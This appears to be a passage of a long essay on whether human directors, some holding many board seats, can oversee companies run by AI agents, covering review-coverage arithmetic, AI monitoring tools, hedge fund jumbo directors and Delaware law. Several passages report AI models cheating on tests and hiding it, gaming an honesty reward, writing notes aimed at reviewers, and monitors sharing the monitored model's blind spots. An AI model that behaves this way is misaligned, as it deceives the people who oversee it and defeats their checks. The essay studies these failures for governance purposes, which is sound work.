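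In the IBM survey that Gibson describes, 56% of executives said they press ahead when AI deployment gets ahead of governance, and only a third wait until their governance is ready. This fits the first step of Critch's scenario, although the 56% also said they stay within agreed risk limits. Christiano's aligned chief executive, by contrast, would have to volunteer bad news. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. The test did not involve running a company, but on this evidence a board should not count on its agents to tell it when it needs to step in.

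### Why agents might be easier to oversee

In some ways, AI agents could be easier to oversee than human managers. A company can log every command its agents run and every message they send, so its directors don't have to rely on management's reports the way directors did at the Israeli company whose chief executive stopped reporting bad figures.

The company can also rerun an agent. When Anthropic investigated how its models had gained access to other organisations' computer systems during tests, it reran them with some details changed to find out what had made the difference. Nobody can do this with a human chief executive, who remembers the first occasion and knows why the board is asking. A board that wondered whether an agent had favoured a supplier could have the purchasing decision rerun a hundred times with the supplier's name removed.

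Reliable agents would also need fewer refusals. In the earlier example of a board that refuses too often, one action in 100 was bad. If only one in 10,000 were bad, a board with the same error rates would block 200 good actions for every 0.8 bad ones. Its refusals would be worthwhile only if a bad action did 250 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a good one, up from 2.5 times. A board overseeing very reliable agents may therefore be doing its job well even if it rarely refuses anything, as long as it keeps the power to stop the rare action that could do great damage.

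These advantages depend on somebody reading the logs and believing what they find. Anthropic could quote the false police tip word for word, so it had a record, but it took 72 days to find the tip. More complete records would not have prevented another mistake, which the company admitted in August. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use longer.

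Agents may also learn to write for whoever checks them. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed during training that a model was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. The model also exploited a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic undid three days of training to remove the habit. A board would therefore do better to rely on logs recorded automatically by separate software than on the agents' own summaries, although a director with four seats is more likely to read the summaries, which are much shorter.

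### What a director with one seat would still miss

Giving up seats would help with some of these problems much more than others. Let $c$ be the share of actions a director reads, $d$ the chance that the director recognises a bad action after reading it, and $k$ the number of bad actions in the quarter. If the director picks actions at random, the chance of noticing at least one bad action is about

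$$P = 1-(1-cd)^k$$

The table uses the shares from the example of 10,000 actions, 36% for one seat and 9% for four. For $d$, it uses the 13.6% from Anthropic's test and the 5% that people managed after 50 or more requests. Directors might do better or worse than the people in that test.

| | One bad action | 100 bad actions |
|---|---|---|
| One seat, recognises 13.6% | 5% | 99% |
| Four seats, recognises 13.6% | 1% | 71% |
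| One seat, recognises 5% | 2% | 84% |
| Four seats, recognises 5% | 0.5% | 36% |

Extra seats do the most damage when an agent keeps making the same kind of mistake and the reviewer is tired. A director with one seat is then more than twice as likely to notice as a director with many. But even a director with one seat has almost no chance of catching a single disastrous action by reading a random sample of what the agents do, so a board that fears such an action has to identify it in advance and require the agents to ask before taking it.

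A director with one seat could also call an extra meeting sooner after finding a problem. But the meeting's agenda would have no more room, and the director might know no more about AI than a busier colleague. If the other directors had agreed to let the agents run without check-ins because a competitor had done so, the director would be asking them to put their company at a disadvantage.

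## Can AI tools make up for the time that busy directors lack?

An AI tool can read every action that a company's agents take, which no director can. Suppose a tool goes through the 10,000 actions in a quarter and flags the 100 that look most suspicious. A director with four seats has 15 hours for this company, or nine minutes for each flagged action. If the tool flags 80% of bad actions and the director recognises 13.6% of those, as people did in Anthropic's test, the chance of catching a single bad action is about 11%. Without the tool, the chance was 1% for that director and 5% for a director with one seat. On these numbers, using the tool would raise the director's chance more than giving up three seats would.

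The 80% is made up, however, and real tools could do much better or worse.

### The hopeful case

People who expect AI to improve boards usually point to directors' lack of time. INSEAD Knowledge's *A Revolution in Governance*, which also advertises the business school's course on AI for boards, argues that AI could help directors understand a business as well as its executives do. Board work would then become continuous instead of depending on a few meetings a year. If a board oversees AI agents, this could help its directors learn of bad decisions sooner.

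In *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom*, Larcker, Seru and colleagues (2025) expected that directors would search company data themselves and that audit committees would get tools that look for weak controls and possible fraud. With such tools, directors could look up figures that a chief executive had stopped reporting, as the chief executive of one of the Israeli companies did.

Larcker and colleagues also warned that AI monitoring will probably raise many red flags. If the tool in the example flagged 1,000 actions instead of 100, the director with four seats would have 54 seconds for each. Warnings also leave a record, which could count against directors who ignored them. Some directors might therefore prefer a tool that flags fewer actions.

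### What directors use AI for now

Surveys from 2026 disagree about how many directors use AI. In OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey*, 92% of directors had used it for board work in the previous six months, up from 69% in 2025. OnBoard sells board software, so its 531 respondents may be keener on technology than most.

Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026) surveyed mainly company secretaries and lawyers at 92 public companies and 14 private ones. Among the public companies, 47% did not expressly support using AI in board work, and 71% of those who answered did not know whether their directors used it to prepare for or run meetings. Both surveys could be right if many directors use AI without telling the company. Only 8% of the public companies had told directors that they expected a human to review AI output or check its accuracy.

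In 2024, INSEAD researchers interviewed more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads at global companies. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward Thinking Boards Are Using AI* reported that very few had made AI part of their board work. Directors' use of AI has probably grown quickly since then.

Directors currently use AI tools mostly to prepare for meetings, by summarising board papers, analysing reports and drafting questions for management. Some uses come closer to a veto. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes a director whose company often buys others, and who asks an AI tool to argue against every deal. *The AI director that never cast a vote*, from the Institute of Directors NZ, describes a family company where an AI system monitors risk and compliance. The system informs the board's decisions but does not make them.

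AI summaries can help directors get through management's board papers faster, but they don't check what AI agents did, because they can contain only what is in the papers. To catch a false police tip or a wasteful order, an AI tool would need access to the agents' own logs.

In PwC's 2026 survey, 35% of directors named overreliance on AI output, and the weaker human judgment it leads to, among their three main worries about AI.

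### Six human boards and one made of chatbots

Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led an experiment that compared human boards with an AI one. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, describes the design. Six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots received the same agenda and discussed the same business problem in a two-hour meeting. Independent experts and AI assessors then judged each board under eight headings:

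- decision quality
- how easily the company could carry out the decisions
- collective learning
- participation
- use of facts
- fairness of the process
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better than the human boards on almost every criterion. Assessors thought that the human boards went back and forth over their options and rarely set concrete targets. The AI board cited figures from the documents and resolved discrepancies between them during the discussion. It did worse on the informal and personal side of board work. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the researchers' own account, concludes that AI boards will not replace human ones but can already rehearse discussions and reveal blind spots.

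The assessors also noticed that the human directors had made little use of the papers they received before the meeting. This supports the hopeful case, because busy directors lack time to read. But it means the experiment can't separate poor judgment from poor preparation. Executives may also prepare less for an exercise than for a meeting of their own board.

Because there was only one AI board and one business problem, we also can't tell how much the AI board's performance would vary. AI assessors might favour the way chatbots write, though the human experts agreed with them about decision quality. More importantly for a veto, the boards had to settle on a strategy, which is closer to advising than to monitoring. The assessors praised the AI board for reaching clear resolutions, but a board can clearly resolve to approve something it should have refused. A better test would be to hide a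 serious flaw in management's proposal and count how many boards of each kind found it.

Shekshnia suggested to Stern that AI could work out alternatives when management proposes only one option. This could matter a lot, because the Israeli boards almost never had more than one. Yakubovich was more cautious about letting AI act alone, because a single mistake can escalate very quickly, and expected much of people's future work to be being in the right place to catch such mistakes.

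### A chief executive who needs the board less

Managers get AI tools too. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025; last revised August 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a chief executive's AI adviser weakens the board even if the board has its own AI.

In the model, a chief executive finds a possible deal and has an even chance of being able to assess it alone. A chief executive who can't may ask the board for help. Asking improves the odds of success, and so of a bonus, but also reveals that the chief executive could not assess the deal alone. A board that is willing to dismiss the chief executive will then do so, because a replacement is likely to be better.

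Let $A$ be the chance that the board's help solves the problem, $w$ the bonus for success, and $B$ the value of keeping the job. The board's monitoring intensity, $\pi$, is the chance that it is willing to dismiss a chief executive. Shareholders set $\pi$ when they decide how independent the board should be. A struggling chief executive asks for help only if

$$Aw + (1-\pi)B \ge B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi \le \frac{Aw}{B}$$

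If the board is too tough, the chief executive hides the problem. Shareholders therefore choose a somewhat friendlier board than they would otherwise want.

Now suppose the chief executive can privately consult an AI agent that solves a share $K$ of these problems. Staying silent has become more attractive, and the condition changes to

$$Aw + (1-\pi)B \ge Kw + B, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi \le \frac{(A-K)w}{B}$$

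In Ferreira and Li's numerical example, a successful deal is worth 1, $A$ is 0.6, $B$ is 0.048 and the bonus is 0.04, so $\pi$ is 0.50. An AI agent that solves 20% of the problems lowers $\pi$ to 0.33 if the bonus stays the same. But a chief executive with a friendlier board is less likely to lose the job, so the company can offer a smaller bonus of 0.033. The smaller bonus makes asking for help less worthwhile, which lowers $\pi$ further to 0.28. The chance that the company replaces its chief executive after the first period drops from 25% to 14%.

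Because the board has become friendlier, the chief executive still asks it for help and never uses the AI agent for that, so the harm comes entirely from having the option to use the agent. AI that makes the chief executive more skilled also reduces monitoring, but it raises the company's value overall.

Giving the board AI tools only partly reverses the effect. If the tools raise the board's chance of solving the problem by 20 percentage points, equal to the chance that the chief executive's agent can solve it alone, $\pi$ recovers to 0.42. For $\pi$ to return to 0.50, the board's chance would have to rise from 60% to 92%.

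In the model, a tool that lets directors discover the problem themselves makes no difference. The company has already set the chief executive's incentives to make sharing the problem with the board worthwhile, so directors learn only what they would have heard anyway. This is a difficulty for the hopeful case, which relies on directors finding things out for themselves. But the result assumes that shareholders have chosen the right board and bonus, and real shareholders may not have. If chief executives do hide problems, a tool that finds them could still be valuable.

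The model does not include how many seats directors hold, but a busy board would probably give less help. If $A$ were 0.5 instead of 0.6, $\pi$ would be 0.42 without the AI agent and 0.21 with it. By this reasoning, busy directors and a chief executive's AI adviser would each weaken monitoring, and both together would weaken it most.

The model's implications are less clear for a company that AI agents manage. Ferreira and Li assume that only a human can do the chief executive's job, and their result depends on that person wanting to keep it. An AI agent may not care about being replaced, and a company can record what the agent does whether or not the agent reports it. The model therefore fits best while a human chief executive still directs the agents and decides what to tell the board.

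### Who chooses the tool?

In *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (2020), Enriques and Zetzsche object more generally that people tend to compare supposedly perfect machines with fallible humans, and so expect technology to solve the problems of corporate governance. They argue that the main problem is conflicts of interest, which automation does not remove because somebody still has to choose and control the technology, and that person's conflicts can shape what the tool does.

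A tool for directors needs company data, which management usually controls. Executives who expect criticism could choose a tool that writes reassuring summaries, or keep the most revealing records out of its reach. Setting the tool to flag only transactions above $1 million could be enough to hide problems, without any tampering. Enriques and Zetzsche begin with the scandal at Wells Fargo, a US bank that opened about 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge. The fraud began in the retail sales department, so a monitoring tool would have needed data from day-to-day operations to find it.

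One chief executive told the head of Diligent, another maker of board software, that an AI tool could replace a couple of directors. According to Birchall, the chief executive asked half-jokingly whether the tool could cost half as much as those directors, and wanted to make them nervous. A chief executive with that attitude should probably not choose the tool that checks management's work.

Larcker and colleagues expect executives to rehearse presentations by asking AI for the weakest points in their proposals. This could improve the proposals. But if executives use the same tool as the directors, they can also learn which weaknesses it will flag and prepare answers, or reword the proposal until the tool no longer flags them.

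Directors could choose a tool themselves and pay an outside specialist to set it up, but their own interests might still affect the choice. A director with four board seats would welcome a tool that reduces 600 pages to two, and might not look hard for one that sends back 40 difficult questions. The company that supplies the AI agents also has an interest in how closely the board checks them, so it would be a poor choice to supply the checking tool.

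### When the same model manages the company and briefs its directors

Even an honest vendor of AI tools can't prevent correlated error, in which two systems make the same mistakes because they have something in common. If an agent overrates a certain kind of supplier, a tool built on the same model may overrate it too and describe a contract with that supplier as a good one.

In the example of the four-seat director, the tool flags 80% of bad actions. Suppose half of all bad actions come from blind spots in the model, and a tool built on the same model misses all of these. It then flags only 40% of bad actions. The director's chance of catching a single bad action falls from 11% to 5%, about the same as for a director with one seat and no tool.

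More tools help only if they have different blind spots. Three tools that each flag 80% of bad actions, independently of one another, would together flag 99%, but three copies of the model that runs the company could never flag more than half. A board could ask for a tool built on another developer's model, though models trained on similar text may share some blind spots.

A second copy of the same model can still be useful. A copy whose only job was to compare actions with written rules might have noticed within a week that Luna, the San Francisco shop's agent, had lost track of its attendance policy. Copies should help most with memory lapses and least with errors of judgment, where both would reason the same way.

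If the same tool briefs a busy director at four companies, it could also miss the same fault at each of them in the same quarter, and the director would be less likely to spot it from experience on the other boards. Mark Freebairn, who leads the board practice at the search firm Odgers, raised a similar worry about single boards. He told Birchall that AI could become a new source of groupthink if directors rely on a tool that few of them understand.

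These are inferences from how the systems work, and the figure of one half is only an illustration. A company could measure its own figure by giving the tool a set of known bad decisions, some made by the model the tool runs on and some by other models, and comparing the share it flags in each group. Directors who rely on the tool's briefings would have good reason to ask for the result, because automation bias makes them less likely to notice what the tool leaves out.

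### More seats instead of more checking

Directors who save time with an AI tool could spend it on closer review, but they could earn more by taking another board seat, since companies would pay them the same fee however closely they reviewed. Economists would call taking the extra seat a rebound effect, as when people with more efficient cars drive further and use up some of the fuel they would have saved. This is an inference from how companies pay directors, not a finding about what directors do with AI.

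In the earlier example, a director with 60 hours a quarter could read 36% of one company's 10,000 actions. If the director divides those hours equally among $n$ such companies, and a tool lets each hour cover $g$ times as much, then

$$\text{share of actions covered at each company} = 36\% \times \frac{g}{n}$$

A director with two seats covers 18% of the actions at each company. A tool that halves review time ($g = 2$) raises coverage to 36%. If the director then takes two more seats, coverage falls back to 18%. At the average S&P 500 fee, the director's pay has doubled from about $673,000 to $1.35 million, but the original two companies are supervised no better than before.

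The rebound could also be partial. The number of seats then grows by a factor of $g^{\rho}$, where $\rho$ measures the strength of the rebound. The table shows averages over many directors who start with two seats and get a tool that halves review time.

| Strength of rebound, $\rho$ | Average seats | Actions covered at each company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no new seats) | 2.0 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 25% |
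| 1 (full rebound) | 4.0 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 13% |

If $\rho$ is above 1, the companies end up worse supervised than before directors had the tool. This could happen if directors overestimate how much checking the tool does for them.

There are good reasons to expect a weaker rebound. A tool can shorten reading but not meetings. If reading takes half of the 250 hours a year that a seat requires, halving it saves only 63 hours, and a director could take a third more seats rather than twice as many. Directors may also work longer in total when they add seats. They do in the earlier model of seats and attention, and there a director who started with one seat would have to hold four before the benefit of the tool disappeared. The number of seats is also limited, so if some directors hold twice as many, others must hold fewer or none. Most large companies also limit how many seats their directors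 can hold.

AI tools may not save directors time. Larcker and colleagues expect directors to spend substantially more time preparing, because they will have far more information to review. They note that companies that greatly increased the flow of information to their boards reported longer preparation times. If each seat took 300 hours a year instead of 250, a director who spends 750 hours on three boards would have time for only two and a half.

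AI could also raise expectations of directors. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, asks whether investors and courts will start to judge directors by what they could have found with AI. This might make each seat riskier and discourage people from holding several. But Jørgensen, who works for the board software company Board Intelligence, also says AI might let people with less knowledge and experience become directors. Companies would then have more candidates and less need to share the same few.

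The average number of board seats per director at S&P 500 companies shows no rebound so far, but much of the growth in AI use is too recent to have affected the 2025 count. To test for a rebound, researchers would need to know when each director began using AI for board work, how many hours they then spent on each company, and how many seats they held over the next few years. US companies already disclose directors' seats, but they do not have to disclose directors' AI use, and Deloitte's survey suggests that many companies would not know what to report.

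Researchers could compare directors whose board software added AI features early with similar directors whose software added them late, provided that the directors had no say in the timing. If the early group went on to take more seats, that would be evidence of a rebound, but researchers would still have to find out whether supervision had changed. Simply comparing directors who use AI with those who do not would be misleading, because people who want more seats may be the first to look for ways to save time.

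## What happened where one person held dozens or hundreds of seats?

In November 2011, a Financial Times investigation found people who each sat on the boards of more than 100 hedge funds in the Cayman Islands. Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, mostly for institutions and wealthy people. Cayman funds held an estimated $2 trillion at the end of 2011, according to Wilberforce Chambers' *How many times can I do this*.

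These funds resemble companies run by AI agents in that the directors may be the only people whose job is to refuse what the manager wants. A typical regulated Cayman fund has no employees (Mondaq, 2013). An outside manager invests the money, and another firm, the administrator, keeps the books.

### The "jumbo directors"

At least four people held more than 100 seats each, and 14 had more than 70. Reports of the investigation differ on the largest number. Tax Research UK's *The Cayman Islands director almost as flexible as the Sark postman* (2011) quotes a figure of 567 for one person, as does Columbia Journalism Review, but the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Bureau Recommends* (2011) gives a maximum of 247. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year could spend about eight hours on each of 247 boards, or three and a half on each of 567, whereas Yermack assumed 250 hours for one seat at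 an ordinary company.

Each fund paid between $5,000 and $30,000 a year, so 100 seats brought in $500,000 to $3 million. Some of that went to firms that employed the directors.

Clifford, Ellis and Gerken (2017), in *Hedge Fund Boards and the Market for Independent Directors*, studied 5,126 offshore hedge funds between 2009 and 2013, about 80% of them in Cayman. The average outside director sat on 6.5 boards, but the average outside seat belonged to someone who sat on 41. The two averages differ because a director with 100 seats counts once in the first and 100 times in the second. If $\mu$ is the average number of seats per director and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, then

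$$\text{average counted by seat} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

The two averages, 6.5 and 41, imply a standard deviation of about 15 seats. Most of these directors were not especially busy, but most funds had directors who were. The 7.5% of outside directors with more than 20 seats held 51.4% of all outside seats.

The fund's manager chooses the directors, and investors cannot vote on them. Cayman rules required only two directors, who could both work for the manager, yet 79% of the funds had at least one outside director. Clifford and colleagues think that managers appointed outsiders to reassure investors. A director with many clients has a large reputation to lose and does not depend on any single manager, which is similar to what Fama and Jensen argued about ordinary companies. Directors with more seats were also more likely to gain another. A director with one seat had a 5% chance of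 getting another in the next quarter, and a director with 20 had a 50% chance.

Directors could approve or refuse a short list of things: the manager's contract and fees, the value of assets that were hard to price, trades between the fund and its manager, special terms for favoured investors, and limits on withdrawals. In most of these decisions, the manager's interests conflict with the investors'. The directors did not choose investments.

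### Did investors suffer?

On the whole, funds with these directors did better. Clifford and colleagues called a director independent if they served several managers and sold the fund no other services, such as legal work. The researchers searched US regulators' fraud proceedings and found 92 cases involving funds in their sample. Funds with at least one independent director were about 84% less likely to be committing fraud in the following quarter.

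Investors seemed to value these directors too. When an independent director left and the fund did not find another, it lost 4.7% of its capital that quarter. Investors barely reacted when a director who served only one manager left.

Another test used the financial crisis, when many managers stopped investors from withdrawing money. This can protect investors from a forced sale at low prices, but it also lets a failing manager keep collecting fees. Among 230 funds that stopped withdrawals, those with an outside director earned about 2% more per quarter over the next two years. For this test, the researchers knew only whether a director was an outsider, so the result supports having outsiders on the board but doesn't show whether busy ones are better.

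The fraud result could mostly reflect which managers hire which directors. An honest manager gains from a director whom investors trust, while a manager who plans to steal would prefer someone else. The length of the frauds fits this explanation fairly well. They lasted an average of 14 quarters at funds with independent directors and 17 at other funds, so a typical fraud ran for three and a half years even with independent directors.

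Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every alternative. Directors' deaths were too rare in their data for the kind of test that Falato and colleagues ran on ordinary companies. But Clifford and colleagues doubt that managers hired busy directors to rubber-stamp decisions, because a manager who wanted that could appoint two insiders and save the fees. This argument is weaker if a well-known director reassures investors even without doing any work.

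There was also some sign of a limit. Once directors had more than 20 seats, each further seat did less to help them win new ones. In a 2011 survey by the fund services firm Carne, most respondents thought that a director should have no more than 20 to 30. The fraud results provide little evidence about directors with 500 seats, who may have existed. An executive at the Cayman firm Ogier told Institutional Investor's *The Number 500* that some people had that many.

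### Directors who lend their names

A nominee director lends their name to a company that other people run. Tax Research UK applied the term to the jumbo directors in a piece whose title alludes to Sark, an island in the English Channel once known for residents who were nominee directors of many companies at a time. But the best-documented failure in Cayman involved two directors with only a few seats.

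Magnus Peterson, who controlled the London investment firm Weavering Capital, launched the Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund in 2003. Its only directors were his younger brother Stefan and their stepfather, Hans Ekstrom, who was about 79. Neither took a fee. Both formally met the Irish Stock Exchange's test of independence because neither had an executive job with the fund's manager at the time.

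Their veto was complete in law. According to the Grand Court of the Cayman Islands' *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2011), the contract put everything the manager did under the directors' control and review, and their directions overrode its authority. In practice, they signed what Magnus Peterson gave them:

- They received the 2004 accounts one afternoon and faxed them back that evening, with a note that read "Hope it was the right version".
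- Magnus Peterson wrote the minutes of their meetings from a template. All but one set "noted" that the manager had obeyed the fund's investment restrictions.
- In 2007, they signed contracts that made a new company, with the two of them as its only directors, the fund's manager. Nobody ever acted on these contracts.
- They approved special terms for two investors at short notice, without asking how the terms might affect the others.

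Under the restrictions in the minutes, no more than 20% of the fund's assets could depend on any one trading partner, and only a major bank could be the other party to private contracts such as interest rate swaps, in which two parties exchange fixed and variable interest payments. From 2005, Magnus Peterson hid the fund's losses by recording fictitious swaps with Weavering Capital Fund, a company with almost no assets. By the end of 2007, these swaps made up 61% of the first fund's reported assets. Ekstrom was also a director of Weavering Capital Fund, but thought it had been dormant since 2003.

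The administrator sent the directors a report of five to seven pages each quarter. Ekstrom received one in early November 2008, about seven weeks after the bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. Its last page named the other party to the swaps, but Ekstrom read only the first few pages, which mostly listed shareholders, and glanced at the rest. Stefan Peterson also missed the sentence. The fund kept paying investors who withdrew their money, at prices based on worthless swaps, until it went into liquidation in March 2009. The judge found that this caused a loss of at least $111 million.

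The administrator's reports had a section headed "Errors and Breaches", so the directors had assumed that it would warn them if the manager broke the restrictions. But the administrator's contract did not require it to check for breaches, and the fund's offering document made this clear. A board that reviews only flagged exceptions could also wrongly assume that any breach will be flagged.

In 2011, the judge ordered each director to pay $111 million. The judge held that directors could delegate the work but still had to supervise it, and that they could not behave like "automatons" who signed without asking questions. The Court of Appeal of the Cayman Islands overturned this result in *Weavering Macro Fixed Income Fund Limited v Peterson and Ekstrom* (2015). The fund's articles protected directors from paying for losses unless they were guilty of "wilful neglect or default". The appeal judges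 held that the liquidators had to prove a deliberate decision to breach a known duty, and that negligence, "however gross", was not enough. They also thought the directors could reasonably have expected the administrator to report breaches.

The two directors failed because they had no reason to challenge a close relative, not because they held too many seats. Both had enough financial experience to see the problem, and reading the last page of the seven-page report would have taken a few minutes. The trial judge concluded that Magnus Peterson had probably appointed them to avoid "a real board of directors". A professional director with 50 other clients might also have overlooked the sentence on that page, but would have had more to lose.

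### The rules that followed

The Cayman Islands Monetary Authority (CIMA), which regulates the funds, proposed new governance standards in January 2013. The law firm Travers Thorp Alberga (2013) complained that CIMA had put off dealing with perhaps the only legitimate concern, some firms' "lack of self-restraint" in how many seats they accepted per person. CIMA thought a limit might help but would be hard to design, and it commissioned Ernst & Young's *Cayman Islands Hedge Fund Corporate Governance Survey* to find out what the industry thought. Opinion was divided, and Cayman Compass' *Split survey results on limit of directorships* reported that most supporters of a limit wanted to count the managers a director worked with instead of seats.

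Cayman eventually chose registration, under a law that came into force on 4 June 2014, according to Kroll's *Cayman Islands Introduces a Directors Registration Regime for Covered Entities*. Directors of fewer than 20 covered entities must register, and those with 20 or more need a licence as a professional director, according to Conyers' *Directors Registration and Licensing* (2023). There is no upper limit on how many seats a licensed director can hold. If the seats are spread as they were in Clifford and colleagues' sample, licensing affects about one outside director in 13 but covers about half of the outside seats.

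The law also applies only to directors of regulated mutual funds (a category that includes many hedge funds) and certain investment businesses, according to Mourant's *The Director Registration and Licensing Regime in the Cayman Islands*. In a survey that Family Wealth Report described, 86% of investors wanted to know how many seats each fund director held in total.

CIMA also issued guidance for fund directors in January 2014. It had proposed in 2013 to base the guidance partly on the duties set out in the first Weavering judgment, so that judgment influenced the rules even though the two directors won their appeal.

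### One manager or many?

Directors of US mutual funds, which sell shares to the general public, also often sit on many boards, but within one group of funds. At the investment company Fidelity, for example, Clifford and colleagues found three people who were outside directors of 39 funds but of none run by a competitor. US rules require mutual funds to have outside directors, which Cayman's rules did not.

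A director who oversees 39 funds from one group has only one manager's methods to learn. But all of the director's fees also come from that group, and Clifford and colleagues argue that this makes a director easier to win over. To see the trade-off, suppose a director needs $a$ hours a year to understand each manager and $b$ hours to check each fund. With $m$ managers and $n$ funds, the total is

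$$H = ma + nb$$

The table uses 41 funds, which all pay the same fee and are divided about equally among the managers. The hours, 60 for each manager and 15 for each fund, are made up.

| Managers | Hours a year | Fees lost if one manager drops the director |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 675 | 100% |
| 23 | 1,995 | 4% |
| 41 | 3,075 | 2% |

The middle row is close to the Cayman pattern, where the average outside seat belonged to a director who worked with 22.7 managers. That director works full-time and can afford to lose any one client. A director with one manager has an easier job but could lose all their board work by refusing that manager. Many people in Cayman wanted to limit how many managers a director could work with, instead of how many seats a director could hold. That limit would have made directors' work easier but also made them more dependent on each manager.

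Staff can also reduce the hours a director has to work. About 81% of the hedge fund directors with more than 20 seats worked for firms that supply directors, and the largest such firm based in Cayman had more than 200 employees for about 800 funds. A director with 100 seats may therefore have several people doing the reading, help that a retired executive with four corporate seats usually lacks.

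### Would this work for companies run by AI agents?

One director could oversee many companies if the companies were small and similar. If one set of AI agents ran many online shops, a director could spend 60 hours a year learning how the agents worked and then 15 hours checking each shop. A full-time director could cover about 129 shops this way. But if each company had its own products, staff and legal risks, knowing how the agents worked would save very little time. If each company needed 100 hours, the same director could cover only 19.

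Clifford and colleagues give a similar reason why their results differ from Fich and Shivdasani's. A director faces much the same questions at one hedge fund as at another, while an industrial company is hard to understand. A large company managed by AI agents would probably be closer to the industrial company, so the hedge fund evidence does not justify holding dozens of seats at such companies.

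Even when companies are similar, a director can run out of time if they all need help at once. Most of the withdrawal limits in Clifford and colleagues' data date from 2007 to 2009, and each needed the board's approval. If half of a director's 41 funds had each needed ten hours in the same month, the work would have taken about 205 hours, more than a normal working month. Companies that share an AI system could all get the same faulty update on the same day. A director who relies on that shared system to oversee 129 shops could then have less than two hours for each in a working month.

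Hedge funds also separate the people who invest the money from the people who keep the books, whereas AI agents might do both jobs at a company. A separate bookkeeper would help but wouldn't be enough. Weavering had one, and its board still needed to find out who was checking each restriction. A board that sets limits for AI agents could ask for a regular report confirming that a named person or separate program had tested each limit.

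Hedge fund investors can't vote directors out, but they can often withdraw their money when a trusted director leaves, which gives the manager a reason to listen to that director. Shareholders in an ordinary company can vote directors out, but they can usually leave only by selling their shares to someone else, which takes no money out of the company. A director's departure might therefore put less pressure on an AI-managed company than on a hedge fund.

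Much would depend on who chose directors in place of the hedge fund manager. If the shareholders of 40 unrelated companies each picked the same director, that person could refuse a decision at one company and still keep the other 39 seats. If the supplier of the AI agents recommended directors to its customers, a single refusal could put all 40 seats at risk.

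## Does the law make directors pay attention to what AI agents do?

Where fees and reputation don't give directors a reason to watch AI agents closely, the threat of a lawsuit could, but that threat is weak in Delaware, the legal home of most large US companies. Directors there must set up a way to hear about serious risks and must not knowingly ignore what they hear, but they almost never have to pay damages for reading too little.

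### Human directors who may delegate

Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a human being (a "natural person"), and other US states have the same rule. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, describes a possible way around it using a limited liability company, a more flexible kind of business. A person could set one up, sign an agreement that makes it follow an AI system's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. A model law for such companies dissolves one that has had no members for 90 days, though Fagan reads that rule as optional. Strine (2025), a former chief justice of Delaware, objects to arrangements like this in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*. He wants the law to follow the chain of ownership until it reaches humans who can pay for the harm.

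The natural-person rule gives humans the veto, but it does not require them to have much time or to understand the system. They can also hand over most of the work. Langenbucher (2024) explains in *AI Judgment Rule(s)* that directors may delegate decisions but must still organise and supervise the work, and may not abdicate. A board could therefore let AI agents set prices and hire staff, but it could not tell them to run the company and then stop supervising them. The boards in Critch's scenario stop meeting with their automated chief executive, so they might be breaking the law.

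When a board makes a decision, courts usually apply the **business judgment rule**. They presume that the directors took proper care, and uphold the decision if the directors acted in good faith, had no conflict of interest and were reasonably well informed. Directors don't have to collect every available fact, and they can rely on experience and intuition. They aren't liable for an acquisition just because it was a bad idea, even if it loses billions.

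Delaware also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or board committees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. Langenbucher points out that this rule assumes the reports come from humans. If a human finance chief checks an AI agent's figures and presents them to the board, the directors can rely on the finance chief. At a company with no human managers, directors might have nobody whose reports protect them. Courts could instead treat the agent as a tool, like a spreadsheet, but then the directors would be responsible for how they used it.

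### The duty of oversight

The business judgment rule matters less for AI agents than it might seem, because boards never decide most of what the agents do. When harm happens without a board decision, shareholders who sue usually have to argue that directors breached their duty of oversight. Lawyers call this a Caremark claim, after a 1996 Delaware case. Directors can breach the duty by failing to set up any reasonable system for reporting serious risks to the board, or by consciously ignoring the red flags such a system raises.

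In both situations, shareholders have to show that the directors acted in bad faith. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2006 that this requires showing the directors knew they were not doing their job, so carelessness is not enough. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) quotes William Allen, the judge in the Caremark case, who called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

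*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty somewhat more demanding. Contaminated products from the ice cream maker Blue Bell had killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, although this was the risk most likely to destroy the company. The court let the claim go ahead, and courts in later cases have also asked whether directors had a way to hear about "mission-critical" risks.

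AI agents that run most of a company look like a mission-critical risk. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* makes this argument about AI systems that can change how they improve themselves, with few human checks. One of its examples is a logistics company whose routing agent rewrites its own scheduling code overnight. No court has accepted the argument yet, and Delaware courts have not automatically extended *Marchand* from physical safety to software.

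The duty also concerns breaking the law more than losing money. In 2020, hackers broke into the update system of the software company SolarWinds and used it to reach thousands of customers, including US federal agencies. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity, and lost. Stanford Law School concludes from this that a board's lawyers should present control of AI as a matter of safety and legal compliance, because Delaware courts have not held directors liable for failing to monitor a pure business risk unless they acted in bad faith.

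Directors could face a claim under the duty of oversight if an AI agent collected customers' data illegally, but almost certainly not if it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves or overpaid for a competitor. Many of the decisions a board veto is meant to stop are like the last two, legal but bad for the company, and the duty gives directors little reason to look for them.

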